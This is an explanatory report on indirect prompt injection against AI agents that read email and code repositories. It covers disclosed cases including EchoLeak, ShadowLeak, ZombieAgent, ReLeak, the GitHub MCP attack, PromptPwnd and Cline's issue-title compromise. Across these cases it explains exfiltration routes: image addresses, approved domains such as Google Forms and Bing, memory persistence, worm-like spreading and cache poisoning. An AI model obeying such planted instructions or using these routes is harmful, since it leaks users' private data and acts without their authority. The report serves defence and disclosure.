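# Attacks on AI agents through the email and code repositories they read

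## How a stranger's text can direct an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search a mailbox, send a message, edit a file or run a program as well as answer questions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts this with a plain language model, which takes one input and returns one output. An agent tracks its work over many turns, plans a sequence of steps and calls tools to change things outside itself. The organisation that deploys the agent gives it the access it needs to do this. An agent's privileges are the data, credentials and tools it can use while it works.

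Much of the material that people give to agents comes from outside the organisation, such as emails from customers and strangers, or bug reports and code that volunteers send to software projects. An agent has to read this material to sort or answer it, and a sender can include instructions for the agent. If the agent follows them, it does something its user never asked for. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that monitors email and downloads malware in response to a phishing message.

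### One stream of text

A language model receives a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Ordinary software assembles that sequence, starting with the developer's standing instructions and then the user's request. Whenever the model calls a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result, which may be the full text of an email, and the model continues from there. The same sequence then contains text from the developer, the user and whoever wrote the email.

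Models are useful because they follow instructions written in human language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from, as Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. This makes it hard to have them ignore instructions that turn up in emails. Developers do label which parts of a model's input come from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool results no authority. But the model has to learn what the labels mean, and it seems to learn something looser than the developers intended. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whose text the model took itself to be reading. They found that models judge this largely by how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent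 leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion about the source of the text was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the passage to translate contained different instructions. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In Goodside's examples, the person typing was also the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who has no direct access to the system and instead plants text where an application will later retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and showed it working against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion tools. The delivery routes they listed included emails to personal assistants and code in public repositories.

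Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. Willison thinks this confusion is harmful because developers who hear "jailbreak" conclude that the worst outcome is an embarrassed vendor. Indirect prompt injection harms the agent's user or the user's employer.

### From a message to a consequence

Suppose someone asks a mail assistant to summarise the day's messages. The assistant can read the inbox and add entries to the calendar.

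1. An outsider writes. A stranger sends a newsletter, and one sentence in it asks any AI assistant handling the message to put a pancake breakfast in the calendar for Friday.
2. The agent reads. The request covered all of the day's messages, so the assistant fetches the newsletter with the rest. The user need not open it, which makes this a zero-click attack.
3. The model follows. Its input now contains a request from the user and a request from the stranger. It ought to treat the stranger's as material to summarise. Sometimes it treats it as part of the job. Language models do not behave identically on every run, so the same newsletter may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday.
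4. The agent uses its privileges. It calls the calendar tool. The calendar service receives a valid request from a program that has permission to make it, and accepts.
5. Something changes, or data leaves. Here a pancake breakfast appears on Friday. The user also gets the summary, which may be perfectly accurate.

If the assistant has permission to send mail, the same five steps could send the contents of the inbox to a stranger. Only the third step depends on the model's judgement. The organisation decides most of the others when it chooses what the agent reads and what it may do, and the user also has some influence. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against very broad orders, such as telling an agent to go through one's email and take whatever action is needed, because such freedom makes it easier for malicious content to mislead the model.

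The stranger can also hide the sentence from the user. An agent often receives the underlying text from which a mail program or browser builds the page, and this can include hidden text, which the user doesn't see on the finished page. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could steer Bing's assistant while remaining invisible to the user. Hiding the instructions makes an attack harder to notice but isn't necessary; the pancake sentence could appear in plain view in a newsletter the user never reads. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that con artists use on people. A person who glances over the inbox and sees nothing odd therefore still knows little about what the agent received.

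### What "no credentials" means

To send the newsletter, the stranger needs an ordinary mail account. To do the equivalent to a software project, a free account on a code-hosting site is enough. The attacker needs nothing that belongs to the victim or to the company that supplies the agent: no password, no stolen key, no foothold on anyone's computer. Credentials do play a part in the attack, but they are the agent's own, and the agent uses them legitimately as far as any other system can tell. (An attacker may come away with a password at the end, if the agent could read one. That is loot, and the attack did not need it to begin.)

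Injection differs from password theft, where the attacker signs in as the victim and loses access when the password is changed. Agents are also open to that kind of theft, because they identify themselves to other services with secret keys. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect badly. Replacing the keys shuts out the thief but doesn't prevent injection, because the agent will still read the attacker's text.

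Prompt injection more closely resembles ordinary phishing, a comparison OpenAI also makes. A phishing message has to deceive a person, who must then click, type or pay. An injected instruction misleads the software instead, so a well-trained, suspicious employee may never be involved. Injection also differs from a breach of the vendor, in which the attacker breaks into the company that makes or hosts the agent and can reach its customers from there. Injection leaves the vendor's systems intact and running as designed.

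If an agent reads only what staff have written, an outsider without credentials has no way to reach it until somebody pastes or forwards outside content into its view. A successful attack can be hard to spot afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

### The same chain in a code repository

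Programmers keep a project in a repository, which GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, compares to a project folder that holds all the files and their revision history. Each recorded change to one or more files is called a commit, and the repository stores it with who made it, when, and usually a short description. Only people with write access can add commits directly to the project.

Everyone else can contribute through issues and pull requests. An issue is a post on the repository that reports a fault, asks a question or suggests an improvement, and anyone can open one on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change. Typically, an outsider copies the repository, edits the copy and submits the edit, which the project's collaborators then accept or reject. Both issues and pull requests have discussion threads where people can add more text.

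Projects automate many of their chores with continuous integration (CI) workflows, which are jobs that the hosting platform runs in response to events in the repository, such as a new pull request. GitHub's documentation gives the example of a workflow that labels every new issue. The job gets its permission to act from a token, a credential that a program presents in place of a password. GitHub creates a token at the start of each job, limits it to the workflow's repository, and lets it expire when the job finishes.

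For years such jobs followed fixed scripts and needed no language model. When a workflow includes an agent, the agent reads each new issue and decides what to do about it. A stranger who opens an issue therefore starts the job and writes the text that the agent reads. The stranger never sees the token, but the agent can do whatever the token permits. If the maintainers allowed the job to write to the repository, the stranger may be able to get something written there.

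### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this problem long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had its own permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

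A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate access because someone without that access has tricked it. Hardy traced the problem to a compiler that "serves two masters", carrying some authority from each with no way to keep the two authorities separate. A mail assistant is in much the same position when its input contains both its user's request and a stranger's text.

Willison calls three capabilities that together allow data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant that reads and sends email has all three, because the inbox contains both private data and strangers' text, and the assistant can send data out by email. Willison lists disclosed cases in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's own connector for agents and more than a dozen other products, and says that vendors fixed almost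 all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. Such a fix covers only the product as shipped, so a customer who connects it to another tool that can send data out is still exposed.

The trifecta describes the conditions under which an attacker can use an agent to steal data, but an agent that doesn't meet all of them can still do damage. The pancake entry needed no private data or outward channel. An agent that can delete files or approve payments is dangerous with untrusted content alone. OpenAI uses two broader terms that cover these cases. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

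### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In a 2022 post, Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. In an April 2023 update to the post, he called this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

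In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks has become dangerous. In both, data appears to run as an instruction. In a prompt injection, for example, a candidate might hide a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system asks a model to score. But a database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, and parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training a model to prefer the user's instructions, or marking outside content as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain. Security teams who think in terms of SQL injection will therefore wait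 for a complete fix, and David C thinks there is a good chance that none will come.

The post suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. The word "inherently" distinguishes it from an ordinary confused deputy, which engineers can repair. Hardy's compiler could identify which file name had come from the user, but it had no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using for each file. A better design could supply one. A language model cannot be relied on to identify even whose request it is carrying out, so engineers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, chiefly with conventional software that limits what the agent can do. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

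Some researchers are trying to restore the boundary between instructions and data by changing the model's design. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that represents the same word differently depending on whether it arrives as instruction or as data, and reports that fine-tuning a standard architecture alone cannot enforce any separation. David C says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated", which leaves open how often attacks succeed. OpenAI says that in most of the cases it knows of, attacks on ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. The company has also written, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both statements can be true, but the second probably matters more for an agent that reads a public inbox, since a stranger whose first message fails can send another for free.

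## Email assistants that leaked data after reading one message

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published five reports of a single email making a widely used assistant send private data to the email's author. Two were about Microsoft 365 Copilot, two about ChatGPT, and one about Superhuman, an email application. In each case the researchers told the vendor and published after the flaw was fixed. None of the researchers reported that criminals had already found the same method.

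### How an assistant comes to read a stranger's message

An assistant can fetch an unopened email from the mail provider's servers as easily as any other message. It only needs a reason to do so, and ordinary requests give it one.

Some of those requests have nothing to do with email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, including Word, Outlook and Teams, answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from it. The search covers the user's mailbox and stored files, the organisation's internal sites, and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). If an employee asks how parental leave works, the search returns the company's policy and may also return a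 stranger's email that mentions leave. The stranger can't choose the question, but can write about topics employees often ask about. Ravia's team found that Copilot fetched the team's test email for questions on various topics.

If the user asks for a summary of recent mail, a malicious message only has to be recent for the assistant to read it, whatever its topic. PromptArmor, a security company, tested this on Superhuman's assistant and published the result as *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant fetched everything from the past hour, including the malicious message.

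An agent that works alone for a while may read much more. Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT, spends five to 30 minutes on a question, reading websites, documents and, if the user has connected it, a Gmail account. The agent decides what to open while the user is away, so the user has little chance to notice a strange email.

A "zero-click" attack can still depend on something the victim does. In all these cases, the attack took effect only after somebody asked the assistant an ordinary question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in *EchoLeak*, a study of the Copilot case, that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. A person who never used the assistant would be safe from this route, unless the assistant processed every message on arrival.

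### EchoLeak and the image in the answer

The attacker also has to get the data out, which looked difficult with Copilot. Only an organisation's own staff can open a Copilot chat, and Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. That left the answers Copilot showed employees, which can contain links and images that point to web addresses. When a browser requests an address, the server can record it, so an address that includes a line from a confidential email can give that line to the server's owner.

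*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that a researcher reported to Microsoft in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the inbox for sensitive information and put it into a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The main difference from the 2024 flaw was that EchoLeak needed no click, because it used an image, which the browser loads automatically. The attack began with one email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and its answer included an image whose address contained some of that material. The browser sent out the data when it tried to load the image. The employee saw what looked like a broken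 picture. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, because the researchers had managed to keep it out of the sources Copilot cited.

The message could expose anything in the model's input at that moment. Ravia says this included the whole chat history and anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's mail, files and Teams conversations. Copilot can read only what the employee using it is allowed to read, so a message to someone in the finance department is more useful to an attacker than the same message to a new intern.

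Microsoft had three defences in place. A classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into categories, checked incoming content for injected instructions. It missed the email, which read like a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from answers but did not recognise every link format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's, so Aim Labs searched those domains for a service that would itself fetch an outside address. It first found one that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, and then another, part of Teams, that needed no action from the victim.

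Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory followed on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's entry in the industry's catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings assume that an attacker needs no privileges and no action by the user. Ravia writes that Microsoft has confirmed the flaw affected no customers and that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented an attack.

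Fortune, which had the story in advance, called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The underlying method was older, and Willison (2025) described EchoLeak on the day of publication as an extended variant of it. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click or unusual behaviour from the victim, in a product that Reddy and Gujral say more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024. They also call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system. That seems too strong, since the only people known to have run the attack are those who reported it.

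### Superhuman AI and the approved Google domain

PromptArmor's test of Superhuman worked the same way. An unopened email sat in the inbox, the user asked for a summary of the last hour's mail, and the assistant's answer included an image whose address contained the contents of other messages. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails, including financial, legal and medical correspondence, from one answer. In another test, one answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

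Superhuman also had a list of approved domains, which included the one Google uses for its online documents. Google hosts its forms on the same domain, and anyone can create a form and read the responses. PromptArmor created one and had the stolen mail sent to it, which the browser allowed because the domain was on the list.

Superhuman's assistant could also open web pages to answer questions about current events, which gave attackers a second way to extract data. PromptArmor found that an injected instruction could make the assistant open an address containing data from the inbox. The list of approved domains did not prevent this, because the assistant could open any address.

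PromptArmor also found similar flaws in how two related products handled images. Grammarly's document assistant appeared to process only the user's open document and questions. Its input would seldom combine private data with a stranger's text, so PromptArmor judged the risk small. Superhuman Go carried a much greater risk because it could read web pages and also connect to mail and business services. When a user asked it about a page of customer reviews, instructions planted on the page led it to leak financial figures from an email.

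PromptArmor reported the email flaw to Superhuman on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and began deploying fixes a day later. It deployed more fixes on 18 December and, after PromptArmor reported further problems, on 11 January 2026. The two companies coordinated publication for 12 January. PromptArmor reports no criminal use of the flaw.

### Why approved domains and output filters failed

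A website can give the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images and other material. The policy worked in both Copilot and Superhuman, where the browser refused to contact servers outside the list. But approving a domain approves every service its owner runs there. One service may fetch any address a visitor supplies, as the Teams service did for Aim Labs. Another may accept submissions from the public and pass them to a stranger, as Google's forms do. Whoever added the domain probably wanted pictures or documents to display properly and had no reason to think about forms.

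SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, also leaked data through an approved domain. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link itself contained the attacker's instructions, so no agent had to find them in an email. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and files and put what it found into an image address. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the approved list, and its service for fetching images from other sites passed the data on. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) recommends treating any approved domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible exfiltration channel.

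SearchLeak also depended on timing. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any page code in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but it acted only when the answer was complete. Copilot's answers appear bit by bit as the model writes them, and the browser loaded the image as soon as it appeared, so the request had gone out before the safeguard acted. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another Varonis finding that also used malicious links. Microsoft has patched that flaw as well.

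A company that buys one of these assistants can't do much about this, because the vendor writes the list and decides when the filter runs. The customer might have seen the request, though, because it came from a browser on an employee's computer. In EchoLeak, a network log could have recorded the request, but it would have looked like any of thousands of other visits to Microsoft addresses.

### ShadowLeak and data that left from OpenAI's servers

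In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware found a leak that did not pass through the user's browser. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test on Deep Research, with the agent connected to a Gmail account and able to browse the web. The attacker's email looked like routine correspondence about a staff restructuring. Another message in the inbox, from the personnel department, contained an employee's name and address. When the user asked for research on that day's emails, the agent read both messages and opened a web address that sent the employee's details to the attacker, without displaying anything unusual or asking for approval.

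In ShadowLeak, the request that sent data to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's data centres, where Deep Research runs. Companies usually look for stolen data on equipment they control, for example by filtering the web traffic that leaves their offices, running monitoring software on laptops, or setting rules for the browser. The request bypassed all of these, so to the company the theft looked like an employee using ChatGPT. OpenAI might have had a record of the request, but the company did not.

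The agent also had fewer limits on where it could send data than a browser would have had. Radware says ChatGPT restricted the domains from which an answer could load images, but its researchers saw no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open. Without one, an attacker does not need to find a service on an approved domain through which to send the data.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then marked it as resolved on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates the publication to 18 September. *Compositional Threat Analysis* stresses that the finding was not evidence of a campaign against real victims. That is correct, but the absence of reports is only weak evidence that no one was attacked, because a company that lost data this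 way would have had nothing in its own records to report.

### ZombieAgent and the limits of the repair

Earlier attacks of this kind had all worked by adding stolen data to a web address, so OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. Radware still got data out without breaking this rule, using a new attack it called ZombieAgent.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT whose basic version again needed one email and an ordinary request. When a user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, it read the inbox, including the malicious message, and sent private information out through OpenAI's servers before the user saw any of the content. Radware says the attack could also steal data from the user's past chats, ChatGPT's memory, and connected services such as Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub.

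Radware used ChatGPT's memory, which keeps facts about a user from one conversation to the next, to make an attack persist. The user had to share a malicious file with ChatGPT once, so this version was not zero-click. The file's instructions were then saved to memory, and ChatGPT leaked data whenever the user wrote to it, even in a new chat. OpenAI had anticipated some of this and had stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connected service in the same conversation, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected service afterward. In another demonstration, the researchers altered the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, which could lead it to give harmful advice even if no data leaked.

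Radware also showed how the attack could spread. The email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which could mail the same message to each address. Nothing would happen until a recipient used ChatGPT with a connected mailbox, so the attack would probably spread more slowly than a classic computer worm. It could still reach many people in an organisation, because colleagues email each other often and one inbox contains many of their addresses.

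The first report went to OpenAI on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware's account, published on 8 January 2026 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, mentions no criminal use.

| Case | What the message could reach | Exfiltration channel | Where data left from | Who fixed it, and when | Criminal use |
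|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Chat history, plus any mail, files and Teams chats that Copilot had fetched | Image in the answer, by way of an approved Teams service | The user's browser, then Microsoft's servers | Microsoft, May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | The connected Gmail inbox | Web address that the agent opened | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI, early August 2025 | None reported |
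| Superhuman AI | Other emails in the inbox, over 40 of them in part | Image in the answer, by way of a form on an approved Google domain; also web browsing by the agent | The user's browser, for the image | Superhuman, 8 December 2025 to 11 January 2026 | None reported |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Connected services, past chats and memory | Web addresses that the agent opened | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI, 16 December 2025 | None reported |

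Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and OpenAI took roughly seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and nearly twelve to fix ZombieAgent. Superhuman removed the immediate danger in three days by turning features off before it had a proper fix. Microsoft's and OpenAI's customers kept using the affected products in the meantime and had no way to know about the risk.

### What the researchers arranged

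The flaws were real. Microsoft issued an advisory for EchoLeak, OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak, Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, and Superhuman repaired its products. It is harder to say how dangerous the flaws were in practice. Aim Security, Radware and Varonis all sell protection against attacks like these, so their descriptions of the danger call for some care. Reddy and Gujral are academics, but their account of EchoLeak relies heavily on Aim Labs' report and not on a second experiment.

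Radware also controlled both sides of the attack. It wrote the malicious email, made sure that the inbox contained personal data worth stealing, and chose the user's request, which asked the agent to check every source that might have information about a new employee process. The malicious email was also about personnel matters, so it fit the request. An outsider would have to guess what is in the inbox and what its owner will ask. The email must also get through the spam filter. Reddy and Gujral assume that it does, which is plausible for plain text without an attachment.

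Radware claims a 100% success rate for ShadowLeak, meaning that every attempt succeeded when it repeatedly tested the final email in its own set-up. It does not say how many tests it ran. The agent refused the first versions of the email outright, and later versions worked only some of the time. The figure therefore shows that a determined team eventually found a message that worked reliably on that product in that month, not how likely a stranger's first attempt is to succeed against an arbitrary mailbox.

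Still, criminals have some of these advantages too. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, connect a mailbox full of invented correspondence and test attacks until one works. Failed attempts take little effort, and the intended victim never sees them. An attacker who doesn't know what is in an inbox can also compensate by writing to a thousand people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

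All of these particular routes are closed, but the newest case suggests that the problem was not limited to an early period when Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and vendors had not yet learned what to look for.

### ReLeak, a year and a half after EchoLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after a change of owner, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions arrives and stays unread. When the user later asks Copilot for something legitimate, Copilot fetches the email and leaks confidential data.

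The three ReLeak attacks differ in how the data gets out. One uses an image address, and Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the browser sent the data to the attacker through Bing, the Microsoft service that had also passed on data in SearchLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the other two channels as code and a link to a saved file. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed in this case.

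Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no use against real customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. They sell a remedy, so they have an interest in saying so, but the record supports them on one point. After Microsoft and OpenAI each fixed a leak, researchers got data out of the same product by another route. Closing one route still leaves the assistant reading strangers' mail alongside private data, unless the vendor also separates the part that reads from the part that can act. A security team that had studied only EchoLeak would have known to check images and links, but would have had no particular reason to check whether Copilot could send data out by running code.

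## Agents that act on issues and pull requests from outsiders

Many projects run an agent on every new issue or pull request, so an outsider who writes to a code repository, unlike the sender of an email, often doesn't have to wait for somebody to ask the assistant a question. *Comment And Control* (Guan, Liu and Zhong, 2026) calls this kind of attack "proactive", in contrast to a planted web page, which has no effect until a victim asks an assistant to read it.

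Most of the disclosed cases are demonstrations that researchers ran with test accounts or reported privately to the vendor. In one case, an outsider published an unauthorised version of a product made by the coding-tool company Cline, and people installed it.

### What starts the agent and what it can reach

Popular projects receive more issues and pull requests than their maintainers can comfortably read. In *PromptPwnd*, an investigation published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, Daelman lists chores that maintainers now pass to agents, including sorting new issues, labelling pull requests, summarising long threads, answering users' questions, suggesting fixes and drafting release notes.

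A workflow file in the repository lists the events that start a job. For agents, these are usually a new issue, a new comment, and a new or updated pull request. An outsider can cause any of them on a public repository. GitHub then starts a temporary machine, called a runner, which loads the agent and gives it the new text. Nobody at the project has to do anything for this to happen.

The runner usually holds several credentials, including the job's GitHub token, with whatever permissions the maintainers chose, and a key for the model provider. Maintainers can also store other secrets in the repository's settings, such as a token for publishing releases, and pass them to any job that needs them. In a Google workflow that Daelman studied, the runner for an agent that sorted bug reports held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests, which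 is far more access than that task needs.

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish an action, a ready-made workflow component, that runs their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. By default, both actions run only if the person who triggered the job has write access to the repository. But outsiders file most bug reports, so a project that wants the agent's help with those reports has to turn this check off. Anthropic's setting for this is called `allowed_non_write_users`, and Daelman considers opening it to everyone extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a job could almost always get a privileged GitHub token out of it. This worked even when the workflow did not paste the attacker's text into the agent's instructions, because Claude could fetch the text with its own tools. Codex's action also removed the agent's administrator rights on the runner by default, so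 a project had to weaken two settings before it was vulnerable.

### The difference between `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`

Pull requests posed a security problem before anyone used agents. Maintainers want to test a proposed change before accepting it, which means running a stranger's code. The stranger normally submits the change from a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. GitHub offers two triggers for jobs that respond to these pull requests.

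With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the job on the proposed version of the project. That version includes any edits the outsider made to the workflow file, so the outsider can decide what the job does. When the change comes from a fork, GitHub therefore withholds the project's secrets by default and gives the job a read-only token. Even if an agent in this job follows a malicious instruction, it can steal or change very little. The agent might not run at all, because the key for the model is one of the withheld secrets.

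With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the project's own version of the workflow file. Because the outsider can't edit that version, GitHub lets the job use the project's secrets and a token with write access. The trigger exists for chores such as labeling an outsider's pull request, which a read-only token doesn't allow. It is reasonably safe as long as the job doesn't run anything the outsider supplied. An agent makes that condition hard to meet because, even if the job runs only the project's code, the agent reads the outsider's title, description and changes and may follow instructions in them.

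A review agent triggered by `pull_request` fails on outsiders' submissions because it can't access the key it needs. A maintainer can fix this by changing one word in the workflow file, replacing `pull_request` with `pull_request_target`, but the agent then reads strangers' text in a workflow that has access to the project's secrets. Guan and colleagues note that some repositories are configured this way.

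GitHub has no equivalent of the safer trigger for issues. When someone opens or comments on an issue, GitHub runs the project's own workflow file, and the job can receive secrets no matter who wrote the text. Most of the attacks below begin with an issue.

### The GitHub MCP server and a user's private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes the earliest case, an attack on a user with both public and private repositories. A person started the agent, which used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other services. The server lets an agent work in repositories through its user's account.

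The researchers created a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private projects. They opened a malicious issue on the game, which anyone on GitHub could have done, and then asked Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the malicious issue, collected information from the private projects and put it in a new pull request on the game. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary, and a plan to move to South America.

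Claude's desktop application asks the user to approve each tool call by default. A user who read those requests would have seen the agent asking to open private repositories to answer a question about a public game. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. This is plausible because an agent that needs permission for every step saves little time.

GitHub could not fix this by changing its server, because the server had no bug. It received valid requests from an account that was entitled to make them. Invariant Labs recommends restricting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce the rule. In August 2025, GitHub added a check to its hosted version of the server (GitHub, 2025). The check looks for exposed secrets in anything an agent sends to a public repository and blocks the call if it finds one, although most users can override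 the block. This helps with keys and tokens, which have recognisable formats, but it would probably have missed the salary.

### PromptPwnd and an agent that nobody was watching

Daelman and his colleagues found much the same weakness in automated jobs, where no user is present to approve anything. Their main example was the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Google used a Gemini model there to sort new issues, which anyone with a GitHub account could open.

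The team made a private copy of the repository with test credentials and submitted a bug report that described a broken login button and included instructions to the agent. The agent edited the issue to include the Gemini key and the GitHub token. On the real repository, anyone could have read them. Daelman says the same method could have exposed the Google Cloud token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of receiving the vulnerability report.

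The agent in this test had the job of sorting issues, and its tools let it view, edit and comment on them. Anyone can read the edits it makes to issues on a public repository, so an attacker could use the agent to exfiltrate data even though it could not send email and had no need to browse the web.

Aikido also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the flawed pattern, which does not mean that they suffered thefts. Daelman explains that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route to exploitation, and that some could be exploited only by someone who was already a collaborator on the project. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for the pattern. Within a few months, however, a company that was not among Aikido's examples had a real incident.

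### Cline, from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* is unusually frank about how the company lost control of a release.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude analysed each new issue. The company turned off the write-access check, so any GitHub user could start the workflow. It also let Claude run shell commands on the runner. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that led Claude to run commands the attacker chose.

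The job's token could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code, and the job had no credentials for publishing releases. A reviewer might have concluded from these permissions that an attacker could do nothing worse than vandalise the issue tracker.

Automated jobs tend to need the same files each time, so GitHub lets a job save files in a cache for later jobs to reuse. Cline's issue-sorting job shared its cache with a nightly job that built and published releases and had the publishing credentials that the issue-sorting agent lacked. An attacker who took control of the first job through an issue title could replace the cached files with altered ones. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code, putting the credentials at risk.

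Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report. Khan published the details on 9 February, and within 30 minutes the company had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun to replace its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two marketplaces that distribute its editor extension. Cline distributes its command-line program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. Cline then checked an npm management page, which showed no active tokens. The page did not list the exposed token, which was still active.

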